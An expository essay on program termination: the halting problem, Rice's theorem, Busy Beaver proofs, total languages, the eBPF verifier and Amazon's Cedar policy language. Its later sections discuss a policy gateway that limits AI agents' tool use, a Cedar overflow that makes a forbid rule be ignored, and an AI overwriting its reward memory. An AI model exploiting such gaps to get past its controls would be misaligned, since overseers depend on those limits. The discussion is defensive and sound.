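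Turing described the method of ranking functions in 1949, in a short conference paper, *Checking a Large Routine*. Its example is a routine that computes factorials (1 × 2 × 3 × … × n) by repeated addition. Turing proposed that the programmer supply the falling quantity and a second person check it. For a mathematician, Turing suggested (n − r)ω² + (r − s)ω + k, where ω is an infinite number larger than every whole number. This amounts to comparing triples (n − r, r − s, k) in dictionary order. The "less highbrow" alternative was the whole number 2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k, which falls in the same way as long as r − s and k stay below 2⁴⁰.

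### A short program that nobody can settle

The method fails if nobody can find a ranking function, and this can happen with very simple programs. The following one takes a positive whole number:

```
collatz(n):
    while n is not 1:
        if n is even:
            n = n / 2
        else:
            n = 3 * n + 1
```

Given 6, the program goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 and stops at 1. Given 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. The Collatz conjecture, which dates from the 1930s, is that the program stops on every positive whole number. Computers have confirmed this for every number up to about 2.36 × 10²¹.

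The number n isn't a ranking function, because it rises whenever it is odd. It does tend to fall in the long run. The program roughly triples an odd n and then halves it, on average, twice before the next odd number, which multiplies n by about 3/4. But a ranking function has to fall at every step. The number of steps left before n reaches 1 does fall by exactly 1 at every step, and every program that stops has a ranking function of this kind. However, the number of steps left exists for every n only if the conjecture is true, so using it would assume what we want to prove.

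A small change to the program can make it run forever. With `3 * n - 1` in place of `3 * n + 1`, the program goes from 5 to 14, 7, 20, 10 and back to 5.

AI systems settled many famous mathematical problems in the second half of 2026, but the Collatz conjecture was still open at the start of December. On 1 December, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested it as perhaps the hardest open conjecture that is simple to explain. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work together on mathematics, also describes the full conjecture as open. It publishes a partial result from September 2026 by Lech Mazur, whose proof was checked in Lean. Mazur proved that, below any large enough limit, at least a fixed fraction of the numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps, which is about 430 steps for n near 10¹⁸. A termination proof would have to cover the remaining numbers too.

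### Why no procedure settles every program

It would be convenient to have a program `halts(P, x)` that always stops, answering "yes" if program P stops on input x and "no" if P runs for ever. To see that no such program can exist, we can use the same trick as with `contrary`, and write a program that does the opposite of what `halts` predicts:

```
opposite(P):
    if halts(P, P) is "yes":
        loop for ever
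    stop
```

When `opposite` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` returns "yes" and stops if `halts` returns "no", so `halts` is wrong either way. Any program written to do the job of `halts` therefore fails on at least one case.

Turing's 1936 proof was about whether a machine ever prints a certain symbol. Christopher Strachey, a British computer scientist, published a proof much like the one above in a 1965 letter. He recalled in the letter that Turing had once explained a proof to him in a railway carriage, but that he had forgotten the details.

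Suppose we build `opposite` from a weaker checker, which always stops and is sound but may return "don't know". By the same reasoning, the checker can't return "yes" or "no" for `opposite` running on its own text, so it must return "don't know". But then `opposite` stops, so we have proved something that the checker couldn't. We could add this case to the checker as a special rule, but the new checker would have its own `opposite`, for which it would also return "don't know".

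### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to nearly everything else that programs do, in a theorem published in 1953. Take the property "returns 4 when given 2", which `double` has. Suppose we had a procedure that could decide it for every program. Given any program P and input x, we could write:

```
combined(n):
    run P on x
    return double(n)
```

If P stops on x, `combined` then behaves exactly like `double`, so it returns 4 when given 2. If P runs for ever on x, `combined` never returns. We could therefore find out whether P stops on x by using our procedure to check whether `combined` has the property. Since no procedure can do that for every P and x, no procedure can decide the property either.

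The same argument works for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. If a program that never stops lacks the property, we replace `double` with any program that has it. If a program that never stops has the property, as with "never returns an odd number", we replace `double` with a program that lacks it and swap the two answers.

"Behaviour" here means what output, if any, a program returns on each input. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text or running time, some of which are easy to decide. For example, we can find out whether a program stops within 100 steps on the input 0 by running it for up to 100 steps.

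Both theorems rule out any single procedure that always stops and is right about every program. They still allow a proof about a particular program, such as the four lines about `gcd`, a procedure that is right about every program in a restricted class, or one that sometimes answers "don't know". People also cite Rice's theorem against attempts to verify AI agents, but whether that argument holds depends on if the verifier needs the general procedure or one of these alternatives.

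However, the theorems don't guarantee that a proof exists for every program. Suppose a sound formal system contained a proof of non-stopping for every program and input where the program runs for ever. We could then run any program while searching for such a proof, and eventually either the program would stop or we would find the proof. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So every sound formal system lacks a proof for some program that runs for ever.

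Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, describe a 748-state Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but by a theorem of Gödel's ZF can't prove this. In September 2026 a Twitter user working with the AI model GPT-6 Astra reported a 256-state machine for which the usual axioms of set theory can't settle whether it halts, according to *TMBR* (2026), BusyBeaverWiki's monthly digest of research on small Turing machines. These machines are designed so that the axioms can't settle whether they stop. A programmer who writes an ordinary loop usually has a reason to expect it to end, and that reason can often be turned into a ranking function.

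### One input and every input

The halting problem concerns one program and one input, but people who verify software usually want to know that a program stops on every input in the specification, which is harder to settle in general. If a program stops on a particular input, running it for long enough will confirm that. Running `collatz` on 27 for 111 steps proves that it stops on 27, but no number of runs can prove that it stops on every n.

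The Rice–Shapiro theorem says that a general method can confirm a property of a program's input-output behaviour only if some finite list of inputs and outputs guarantees it. No finite list guarantees that a program stops on every input, because another program could match the whole list and run for ever on some other input. So no general method can confirm that a program stops on every input whenever it does, even if the method is allowed to run for ever on programs that don't.

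No general method can confirm the opposite either, that a program runs for ever on at least one input. A program that never stops has this property, but it produces no outputs, so its list of outputs would have to be empty. Every program matches an empty list, so every program would have to run for ever on some input, which is false.

Suppose we had a device that could always determine correctly whether a program stops on a given input. We could use it to test the inputs one after another, and would eventually find one on which the program runs for ever, if there is one. If the program stops on all of them, the search never ends. Logicians have proved that no other way of using the device would avoid this problem.

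For a particular program, though, proving that it stops on every input may be easier than confirming by simulation that it stops on one. The proof that `gcd` stops on every pair of numbers is only four lines long, but simulating `ack` on the single pair (4, 2) until it stops is infeasible.

### Real computers have finite memory

People often object, correctly, that the halting theorem is about machines with unlimited tape, which no real computer has. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it receives nothing from outside and is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same cycle for ever. We could therefore decide whether any program on that computer stops by running it for 2ⁿ steps.

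This works for a program that uses very little memory. With 32-bit numbers, `countdown` starting from 7 goes through every odd number in the range and returns to 7 after 2³¹ passes, which takes about two seconds at a nanosecond per pass. The limit on memory can also change whether a program stops. When n is −1, `total` runs for ever if numbers can be any size, but with 32-bit numbers it stops, because k climbs to the top of the range, wraps round to the bottom and reaches −1 after 4,294,967,295 passes.

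The number of states grows too fast for this method to be practical for any but very small memories. Going through all the states of 100 bits at a nanosecond each would take 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. One gigabyte is 8 billion bits, and the number of states it allows has about 2.4 billion digits. The checker also needs more memory than the computer it checks, because it has to hold a copy of that computer's n bits and a counter that goes up to 2ⁿ. So finite memory makes the halting problem decidable in principle, but anyone who wants to know whether a real program stops still has to look for a proof.

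### The fifth Busy Beaver number

The largest exercise of this kind so far concerns Turing machines with five states. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how many steps a Turing machine with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, can take before it stops, if it starts on a tape full of 0s. Machines that never stop don't count. The maximum is now called the n-th Busy Beaver number, or BB(n). The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

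No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, we could decide whether any n-state machine stops on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps and checking whether it was still going. But the halting theorem doesn't prevent people from finding BB(n) for a particular n. Only finitely many machines have five states, so a table listing which of them stop exists. The difficulty is proving that a given table is correct.

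In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. The following year Allen Brady, who had worked out BB(4), predicted that nobody would prove this to be the maximum. Blanchard and colleagues, an online group made up mostly of people without academic posts, began work in 2022 and completed a proof in 2024.

The group had to settle whether each five-state machine stops. Such a machine has ten instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol, and each instruction has 21 possibilities, which makes about 16.7 trillion machines. Most of them differ only in ways that don't matter. For example, if a machine's first instruction is to leave the 0, move right and stay in the same state, it will move right for ever and never use the other nine instructions, so the 794 billion machines that start this way can be settled at once. The group's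 program therefore started with no instructions and filled in each one only when the machine reached it. It also counted machines that differed only in the names of their states as one machine. These two steps left 181,385,789 machines.

The machines that stop were easy, because each stops within 47,176,870 steps and a computer can run it that far. A run alone can't show that a machine never stops. Once the value of BB(5) is proved, any machine still running after 47,176,870 steps is known never to stop, but using this in the proof would be circular. The group instead wrote programs called deciders, which examine a machine and return "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown". If one decider returned "unknown", the machine went on to the next.

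Almost all the deciders look for a particular kind of set of configurations. A configuration is the machine's state, its position on the tape and everything written on the tape. The set must contain the starting configuration and no halting one, and every step from a configuration in the set must lead to another in the set. Such a set is an invariant, used here to prove that the machine never stops. For the machine that always moves right, the set might be "first state, blank tape, any position".

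No decider worked on thirteen of the machines, so each needed its own proof. One of them, Skelet #1, eventually repeats itself, but only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, which would take over 10³⁵ years at a nanosecond each. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

In his earlier proof for four states, Brady settled the last few machines by reading long printouts until it was clear "to the author's satisfaction" that they would never stop. For five states, the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq, checked the group's whole proof. The proof contains the deciders and the program that lists the machines, with proofs that both are correct, and Coq runs this code as part of the check. The check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq only has to read a 121-line file that states the theorem and defines its terms. According to BusyBeaverWiki,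 Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's AI model Claude in July 2026 to translate most of the proof into Lean, and the translation was complete by 25 July.

### What is known about the sixth

Nobody knows the value of BB(6), and some six-state machines that stop run for too long to simulate. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the longest-running one known, found by a contributor called mxdys in June 2025, takes more steps than a tower of powers 10^10^10^… whose height is itself an enormous tower of the same kind. People know it stops because they have proved rules that each summarise a vast number of its steps.

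Counting equivalent machines as one, mxdys had 1,064 undecided machines left in late July 2026, 797 at the end of September and 608 on 30 October. BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of the speed-up in September to AI solvers.

Some of the remaining programs look very hard, because whether they stop depends on a problem like the Collatz conjecture. The best known is Antihydra. It starts from 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x with 3x/2 and an odd number x with (3x − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops if the count of odd numbers ever exceeds twice the count of even ones.

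If each number were odd or even at random, like a coin toss, the two kinds would stay roughly equal in number, and a large excess of odd ones would become less and less likely. On this assumption, Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that Antihydra ever stops at about 5 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵. I don't think anyone should expect it to stop. But a fixed rule determines the numbers, not chance, and the group notes that a poor probabilistic model can predict with certainty that a machine will stop even when a proof shows that it won't.

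A complete description of how a machine works may also leave open whether it stops. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system built at Google DeepMind that simulates a machine, looks for patterns on its tape, guesses rules that summarise many steps at a time, and proves in Lean that the machine follows them. It did this for eleven six-state machines that had no published analysis. Each stops only if a certain Collatz-like sequence reaches a halting condition, and nobody knows whether any of these sequences does. John Conway proved in 1972 that no general procedure can decide, for a broad class of Collatz-like rules and any starting number, whether the sequence reaches 1.

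Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly as a joke because Brady's earlier prediction turned out to be wrong, that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6).

### When a termination tool answers "don't know"

Programmers don't have to find every ranking function themselves. Automatic termination tools, such as AProVE from RWTH Aachen University, take a program and try to prove that it stops on every input. Consider this loop:

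```
climb(n):
    while n < 100:
        n = n + 1
```

A tool can search for values of c and d that make the expression c × n + d fall by at least 1 on each pass without dropping below 0. Here c = −1 and d = 100 work, giving the ranking function 100 − n.

Many tools analyse programs that call themselves using the size-change principle, which Chin Soon Lee, Neil Jones and Amir Ben-Amram published in 2001. Such a tool records, for each call, which inputs fall and which at least don't rise. It then checks that every endless sequence of calls would make some whole number fall infinitely often without ever rising, which is impossible. In `ack`, an endless sequence would either lower m infinitely often or, from some point on, keep m fixed and lower n at every call. The tool can therefore prove that `ack` stops even if nobody specifies dictionary order.

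Tools can also prove that a program runs forever on some input, by finding a set of states that the program can enter but never leave. For `countdown`, the odd numbers are such a set. The tools are complicated and may contain errors, so some write out their proofs for a separate checker to confirm.

If a tool finds neither kind of proof, or runs out of time, it returns "don't know" or "maybe". The tool may lack a fact that it needs, so this result isn't evidence that the program runs for ever. To prove that `gcd` stops, for example, it needs the fact that a remainder is smaller than the divisor. If a programmer states and proves that fact, the result may change to "yes". Microsoft's Terminator, a tool from the 2000s for checking Windows device drivers, showed the programmer a path through the program that it couldn't prove would end, so the programmer could look there for an error or for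 an argument missing from the proof.

For `collatz`, no such hint is likely to help, because a correct "yes" would prove the Collatz conjecture. The programmer can instead change the program, for instance by adding a counter that starts at 10,000, falls by 1 on each pass and ends the loop when it reaches 0. The counter is a ranking function, so the new program always stops. But it may stop before n reaches 1, and users of the result have to allow for that. Some programming languages require a change like this, because they reject any program for which their termination check returns "don't know".

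## Choosing a language in which every program stops

A programmer can avoid looking for a ranking function for every loop by working in a total language, in which every accepted program stops with a result on every input. The drawback, as with Java's rule about unset variables, is that the compiler also rejects some harmless programs.

A total language can't be Turing-complete, because a Turing-complete language has to express computations that never stop. Every total language also lacks some programs that do always stop, which matters more because few people want an infinite loop.

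### A program missing from every total language

Consider the programs in a total language that take a whole number, 0 or more, and return another. Each program is a finite text, so a computer can generate all possible texts in order of length and keep the ones that the compiler accepts. This gives a list of programs f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Suppose the list starts with these four:

| Program | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
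|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀(n) = 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f₁(n) = n + 1 | 1 | **2** | 3 | 4 |
| f₂(n) = 2n | 0 | 2 | **4** | 6 |
| f₃(n) = n² | 0 | 1 | 4 | **9** |

Adding 1 to each number on the diagonal (0, 2, 4 and 9) gives 1, 3, 5 and 10. These are the first values of a new function, d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1.

1. A computer can calculate d(n) by generating the list as far as fₙ, running fₙ on n and adding 1.
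2. This calculation always stops, because fₙ belongs to a total language.
3. If d were on the list, it would be f_k for some number k, and d(k) would equal f_k(k).
4. But by definition d(k) equals f_k(k) + 1, and no number equals itself plus 1. So d is not on the list.

Adding d to the language as a built-in instruction doesn't help, because the larger language has its own list and its own missing program.

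The argument requires a compiler that can always determine whether a text belongs to the language. Nobody could write such a compiler for a language defined as "all C programs that stop on every input", so that definition offers no practical way around the argument. *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming* (Turner, 2006) concludes that we can't separate the power to compute everything computable from the possibility of running for ever. A Turing-complete language does contain d, as f_k for some k. There is no contradiction, because to find d(k) the program must first find f_k(k), which is d(k) again, so it never returns.

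### Languages that contain their own interpreter

An interpreter is a program that takes the text of another program and an input, and returns what that program would return. Suppose a total language contained its own interpreter, `interpret(n, x)`, which returns fₙ(x). Then d would take one line:

```
d(n):
    return interpret(n, n) + 1
```

Because d can't be in the language, the interpreter can't be either. Conor McBride used this argument in *on termination* (2003), a message to a programming mailing list, to show that any total language leaves out some total programs.

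David Turner, who designed several programming languages, thought that programmers could accept this limitation. In *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995), he pointed out that a slightly stronger total language can contain the interpreter for a weaker one, and a third language can contain the interpreter for the second. A total language can also contain its own compiler, because a compiler translates programs without having to run them, and this is of more practical use.

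*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presented a self-interpreter for F-omega, which looked like a counterexample. F-omega is a total language in which every expression has a type, such as "number" or "function from numbers to numbers". In the paper's system, the data that represents a program also has a type, which depends on the program's type. The diagonal argument requires giving a program its own representation as input, as `interpret(n, n)` does. The type checker need not accept this, because the first n must represent a program and the second must be a suitable input for that program.

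How much this achieves depends on what counts as an interpreter. Andrej Bauer's *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016) showed that practically any total language with numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter by Brown and Palsberg's definition. Bauer's example essentially pairs each program with a number that encodes its text, and the interpreter just extracts the program from the pair. Bauer admitted that this abused the definition and that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter had a better structure, and asked for a definition that would capture the difference.

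Most interpreters that programmers use take plain text, check its types themselves and return an error message if the check fails. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, proved that F-omega can't contain both an interpreter of this kind and a function that joins a program's text to its input. All texts have the same type, so F-omega's type checker no longer blocks the diagonal step. The exception is real, but it doesn't give a total language an interpreter that could run any program somebody types in.

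### How a language can force programs to stop

The simplest method is to fix the number of passes before a loop starts. Meyer and Ritchie (1967), in *The complexity of loop programs*, studied a language with only five instructions: set a variable to 0, add 1 to it, copy another variable into it, start a loop and end a loop. This program doubles X:

```
LOOP X
    X = X + 1
END
```

If X is 3 at the start, the loop makes three passes and leaves X at 6. X grows on every pass, but the number of passes stays at three because the computer set it to X's starting value. An ordinary `while` loop that compared a counter with X on each pass might never stop, because the counter might never reach X.

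LOOP programs can multiply, raise numbers to powers, find the millionth prime and calculate the digits of sin(½). They compute exactly the functions that logicians call primitive recursive. Meyer and Ritchie also showed how to calculate a limit on a program's running time from its length and how deeply its loops are nested. With one level of loops, the limit comes from doubling the input a fixed number of times. With two levels it comes from 2ˣ, and with three from a tower of x twos, which for x = 5 is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. The function that `ack` computes eventually exceeds the limit for any fixed depth, so no LOOP program can compute it, even though `ack` always stops.

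Turner proposed a similar rule for functional languages, in which a program is a set of equations that define functions. A function may call itself only on a part of its input. The program `sum(list)` from the Hollerith exchange obeys this rule, since it calls itself on `rest(list)`. Ordinary lists in Turner's language are always finite, so the circular list that defeated Hollerith's claim can't occur. The language also requires every built-in operation to return something, so 0/0 is 0, and it forbids certain types defined in terms of themselves because they would make endless loops possible again.

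Turner's language resembles LOOP, but its functions can also take other functions as inputs and return them. This lets it compute `ack`, along with every other function that can be proved total from the standard axioms of arithmetic.

The proof assistants Rocq, Agda and Lean also check that functions stop, and they have a stronger reason to, because a definition in these systems is also an equation that people can use in proofs. If a programmer could define `bad(n) = bad(n) + 1`, which calls itself for ever, they could subtract `bad(n)` from both sides and prove that 0 = 1. From there they could prove anything, including that an unsafe program is safe.

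All three languages accept functions that call themselves on a part of their input. Agda also checks whether the arguments decrease in dictionary order, so it accepts `ack` without changes. In Lean, a programmer can name a ranking function, such as b for `gcd(a, b)`, and prove that its value decreases with each recursive call.

### What the guarantee costs

Some ordinary programs need rewriting to fit a total language. Turner estimated that about 80% of the algorithms people usually write already obey the rule about parts of the input, and conjectured that the rest could be rewritten without becoming slower. Quicksort, for example, breaks the rule because it builds two new lists and sorts those. A programmer can instead put the items into a tree and read them off branch by branch, which makes the same comparisons. But Turner found Euclid's algorithm difficult to express naturally.

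Robert Harper, a programming language researcher, used the same algorithm to argue against total languages in the blog post *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014). In a language whose only loop counts down by one, a program for `gcd` needs a hidden timer that also counts down by one, which makes the program longer and slower. Harper accepted that a better total language could avoid this problem, but a theorem that Manuel Blum published in 1967 shows a difficulty that no total language can avoid.

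Blum's theorem concerns functions that a total language can compute, but only with very long programs. Choose any total language and any computable factor, however large. Some function has a program in the total language, but the shortest one is longer, by more than that factor, than the shortest program in a Turing-complete language. We can prove it with another version of the diagonal argument. In a Turing-complete language, write:

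```
beyond(n):
    t = 1
    for each text p of at most 1,000,000 characters:
        if the total language accepts p:
            t = t + (what p returns on n)
    return t
```

`beyond` always stops, because the list of texts is finite and every accepted program stops. Its result is larger than that of any accepted program of up to a million characters, so any program in the total language that computes the same function must be longer than that. Such a program exists, since we could paste all the accepted programs on the list into one enormous text and add up their results. `beyond` itself might take 10,000 characters, most of them for the total language's type checker and interpreter. Raising the limit from a million to 10¹⁰⁰ would add fewer than a hundred characters to `beyond`, but the shortest equivalent in the total language would then be longer than 10¹⁰⁰ characters.

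Nobody needs `beyond`, and it would take far too long to run. Harper concedes in the post that the theorem guarantees only that some bad case exists. But a program with a natural purpose may also stop for a reason that is hard to express. If somebody proved the Collatz conjecture, a total language would accept `collatz` only if the programmer could write that proof in a form the compiler can check. In *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming*, Veldhuizen (2006) proved the general point for programs that generate other programs. Translating such a program into a restricted language that guarantees a property amounts to proving that the program has the property.

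In Lean, the proof that a function stops makes the source text longer but doesn't slow the program down, because the compiler leaves the proof out of the compiled code. AI systems can now write much of the proof. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (Coquand, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude wrote every line of a proof in Agda under Coquand's supervision.

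Total languages have these drawbacks, but they make proofs about the results of programs simpler. Turner gives the example of e − e = 0. This is true when e is any whole number, but in a language such as Haskell, e might be a computation that never returns, and then e − e never returns either. In a total language, the ordinary rules of arithmetic and induction apply to programs without this exception.

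### Running any program for a limited time

A total language can come very close to running arbitrary programs if it limits how long each one may run. The programmer writes an interpreter with an extra input, a number of steps that falls by 1 with each step of the simulated program:

```
run(steps, P, x):
    repeat up to steps times:
        carry out the next step of P on x
        if P has stopped:
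            return its result
    return "out of steps"
```

Even the LOOP language could express `run`, because the number of passes is fixed in advance. The diagonal argument no longer produces a contradiction. Suppose we write a version of d that uses `run` with some limit, and give d its own text as input. To finish, d has to simulate itself and then do a little more, which takes more steps than the limit allows. The simulation therefore returns "out of steps", and d can then return any number.

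McBride (2015), in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, calls the step limit "petrol" and uses it to argue that total languages lose less than people think. A programmer can describe any Turing machine in Agda and run it until the petrol runs out. If the machine hasn't finished, the user can add more petrol and continue. Greg Brown, in *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, wrote a step-limited program in a small total language that simplifies expressions of that same language.

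The proof in Coquand's project uses a system of arithmetic limited to primitive recursive functions. This system cannot define an interpreter for all its own functions, so Claude wrote a step-by-step machine instead, without being told to, but got stuck showing that the machine runs for long enough. Coquand suggested an older method for bounding computations, and Claude used it to construct, for each function f, another function that gives enough steps to compute f on any input. This doesn't contradict the diagonal argument, because each f has its own bound and no single function in the system supplies the bound for every f.

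Anyone who uses a step limit has to decide what happens when a program reaches it. A program that checks whether a robot's next movement is safe could treat running out of steps as "no". That is sound, but a limit set too low would stop the robot from moving at all.

### Proving that programs stop one at a time

Programmers can also keep a Turing-complete language and prove termination only where they need it. Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, looks for a ranking function for each loop and each function that calls itself. If it can't find one, the programmer can supply one in a `decreases` clause, or write `decreases *` on a loop that may run for ever. ACL2, a prover based on Lisp, lets people run a function without a termination proof, but they can't ordinarily use its definition in theorems until ACL2 has proved that the function stops.

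It is also possible to prove that a particular C program stops, even though the language does not guarantee it. In 2009 a research group in Australia completed a machine-checked proof about seL4, about 8,700 lines of C that form the central part of an operating system. The proof establishes, among other things, that every call to the system finishes.

Lean lets programmers mix the two approaches. If a programmer writes `partial` before a definition, Lean accepts the function without a proof that it stops, as long as its result type has at least one value. We could write `collatz` this way and run it. But Lean then hides the function's equation from proofs, so nobody can use it to derive 0 = 1 or to prove anything useful about what the function returns. Anyone who reads that an AI company wrote its software in Lean should therefore check whether the important functions are marked `partial`.

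### Programs that are meant to run for ever

An operating system or a web server shouldn't stop at all, which seems to rule out a total language. What its users want is that each response arrives. Turner therefore separated finite data, such as a list of ten numbers, from "codata", which may go on for ever, such as a stream of requests. An operating system then becomes a function from a stream of requests to a stream of responses:

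```
serve(requests):
    output the answer to first(requests)
    continue with serve(rest(requests))
```

The function may call itself forever, but it must produce the next piece of output before each call. If each answer also takes finitely many steps to work out, every request eventually gets an answer.

A program can easily break this rule without containing an obvious error. Suppose a program reads a stream of numbers and passes on only the even ones. If every number after some point is odd, the program keeps reading and never produces anything again. Turner met this problem with the sieve of Eratosthenes, an ancient method of finding primes by crossing out multiples. A total version has to include a limit on how far away the next prime can be. One such limit comes from a theorem, proved in 1852, that there is always a prime between n and 2n when n is greater than 1.

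Programs that should keep producing output forever are harder to check automatically than programs that should stop. One check applies the size-change principle to both, looking for an input that keeps shrinking or an output that keeps growing. Hyvernat (2024) showed that this check can accept an incorrect definition when a type nests finite data and codata inside each other, and gave a corrected version.

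### A program that always stops can still be unpredictable

People sometimes expect that giving up Turing completeness will make every question about a program answerable. The following program shows why it doesn't. Let M be any Turing machine:

```
watch(n):
    run M on a blank tape for n steps
    if M has stopped:
        return 1
    return 0
```

For every n, `watch` stops after about n steps of simulation, and we could write it in the LOOP language. It returns 1 for some n if and only if M eventually stops. A procedure that could determine whether any given LOOP program ever returns 1 would therefore solve the halting problem, so there is no such procedure. No procedure can determine whether two LOOP programs always give the same result either, because M never stops if and only if `watch` always gives the same result as a program that just returns 0.

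Even a single program of this kind may have a property that can't be proved. If M is the 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, and ZF is consistent, then `watch` always returns 0, but ZF can't prove that it does.

Meyer and Ritchie found a similar limit on questions about running time. A program with deeply nested loops may be much faster than its nesting suggests, for instance because the body of its outer loop never runs. They proved that for programs with three or more levels of loops, no procedure can always detect this.

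Choosing a language in which every program stops does not necessarily make it decidable whether two programs are equivalent. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an online catalogue of systems that turned out to be programmable by accident, says that without Turing completeness one "may be able to easily prove" many useful things, including that two implementations of a protocol are equivalent, but this is true only of some languages. To make equivalence decidable, we have to restrict the language much further. Veldhuizen gives the example of regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. A computer can always determine whether two of them match the same texts, but they can't even express "the same number of a's as b's".

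### Loading programs into the Linux kernel

Linux uses a restricted language in the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the rest of the computer. Since 2014, a system called eBPF has let people load small programs into a running kernel, for example to filter network traffic or watch for attacks. An infinite loop there could freeze the whole machine, and one bad memory access could give an attacker control of it. The kernel therefore runs a verifier on each program and refuses to load any that fail.

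At first the verifier rejected every loop and every program with more than 4,096 instructions. In 2019 the developers changed both rules. The verifier now follows the possible paths through a program, tracking the range of values each variable could have. For privileged users, it rejects a program if it would have to examine more than a million instructions. It accepts a loop if it can follow it to the end within that limit. A loop of 1,000 passes with ten instructions each uses about 10,000 of the million, but one of 200,000 passes would exceed the limit, even though it also stops. Programmers often have to rearrange correct programs until the verifier accepts them.

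To allow longer loops, Linux added a function called `bpf_loop` in 2022. It repeats a piece of code up to 2²³ times, about 8.4 million, and the verifier doesn't have to follow every pass. But these loops can be nested, and three nested loops can make 2⁶⁹ passes, which would take almost 19,000 years at a nanosecond each. The program is still certain to stop, as the rules require, but not necessarily in a practical amount of time.

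The verifier has also accepted unsafe programs. It has more than 20,000 lines of C, and an error in how it calculates ranges can make it accept a program that accesses memory outside its own. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul used such an error to gain full control of an Ubuntu computer from an ordinary user account. Many versions of Linux now let only privileged users load eBPF programs. The failure came from a mistake in the verifier, which nobody had proved correct, rather than from inadequate rules or the diagonal argument.

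### Amazon's language for permissions

Cedar, which Amazon released in 2023, is a much smaller language. Its programs are policies that determine who may do what in an application. It has no loops and no functions that call themselves, so every policy stops. A policy that lets an AI agent issue refunds of up to 500 dollars might look like this:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"support",
    action == Action::"refund",
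    resource
) when { context.amount <= 500 };
```

Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and a `forbid` policy overrides a `permit` policy. The language is weak enough for a computer to answer questions that are undecidable for LOOP programs. Amazon's tools translate policies into logical formulas and can determine, for instance, whether a new set of policies permits any request that the old set refused. The check covers all possible requests, so a company can know exactly how a change to its policies affects what they permit.

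Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language in Lean and proved properties of it, including that `forbid` always takes precedence. Customers use a separate program, written in Rust, which the developers compare with the model on large numbers of random inputs. In 2024 they reported that writing the proofs had exposed four errors and that running the programs in automatic tests had exposed 21 more.

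In December 2025, Amazon announced a service that applies Cedar policies to AI agents. Whenever an agent tries to use a tool, such as one that issues refunds, a gateway checks the request against the policies before passing it on. The gateway's decision depends only on the request and the policies, so the language model can't get an exception by arguing for one. Nobody therefore has to prove anything about the model, much as a proof that a chess program plays legally can ignore the part that chooses the move.

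The guarantee covers only what the policies express. The policy above would permit a hundred refunds of 500 dollars each, because it checks each request separately. To limit the daily total, the application has to keep a running total and include it in each request.

Arithmetic errors can also change the decision. Cedar uses 64-bit numbers, and if a calculation goes outside their range, Cedar ignores the policy that contains it. Suppose one policy permits all refunds and another forbids those for which `context.amount * 100 > 50000`. For an amount above roughly 9.2 × 10¹⁶, the multiplication fails, so Cedar ignores the `forbid` policy and allows the request. If the limit is in the `permit` policy instead, the same error makes Cedar refuse the request.

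### Does provably safe AI need a total language?

A LessWrong user once asked what kinds of safety a programming language would need so that a provably safe AI would also be safe in practice. They thought memory safety might be necessary, so that the AI's program couldn't overwrite the memory that holds its reward function. But a language that guarantees termination by giving up Turing completeness seemed unnecessary to them.

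One reply went further and argued that the language hardly matters. People proving a whole program correct can do so even in C, by also proving that each risky memory access is harmless. A safer language would save some of this work, but the reply predicted that the saving would be a "rounding error" compared with the work of proving that the program does what it is meant to do. Another reply argued that one should prove that an AI won't do something, not that it can't. A third called for more help from the language, including limits on memory and computation that a compiler could check, and suggested combining features of Rocq, Rust and Haskell.

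The questioner was right that a total language isn't necessary, as seL4 shows. It isn't sufficient either, since `watch` always stops and may still be impossible to predict. Somebody may still have to prove that the AI's program stops, because a program that runs forever without any output meets the specification "the program never outputs a dangerous command". Running forever may be acceptable for a system that answers questions. But a self-driving car that has to brake needs an answer in time, and a total language guarantees only that the answer arrives eventually.

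The discussion also mixed up two languages that can be different. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, distinguishes the language of the program from the language in which people state and prove things about it. The program can be written in C, which isn't much like logic, but the language for proofs has to be a rigorous logic. In proof assistants such as Rocq, Agda and Lean, definitions also serve as equations, so the proof language needs a way to keep out functions like `bad`. A team might therefore write its AI system in C or Python and still depend on the proof assistant's termination check.

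The reply about C also depends on the assumption that whoever writes the program will write the proof. That is reasonable for one program that changes slowly, but Linux's developers can't expect a proof from everyone who writes a network filter, and Amazon can't expect one from every customer who writes a policy. In such cases, a restricted language guarantees that every program stops, without a new proof for each one.

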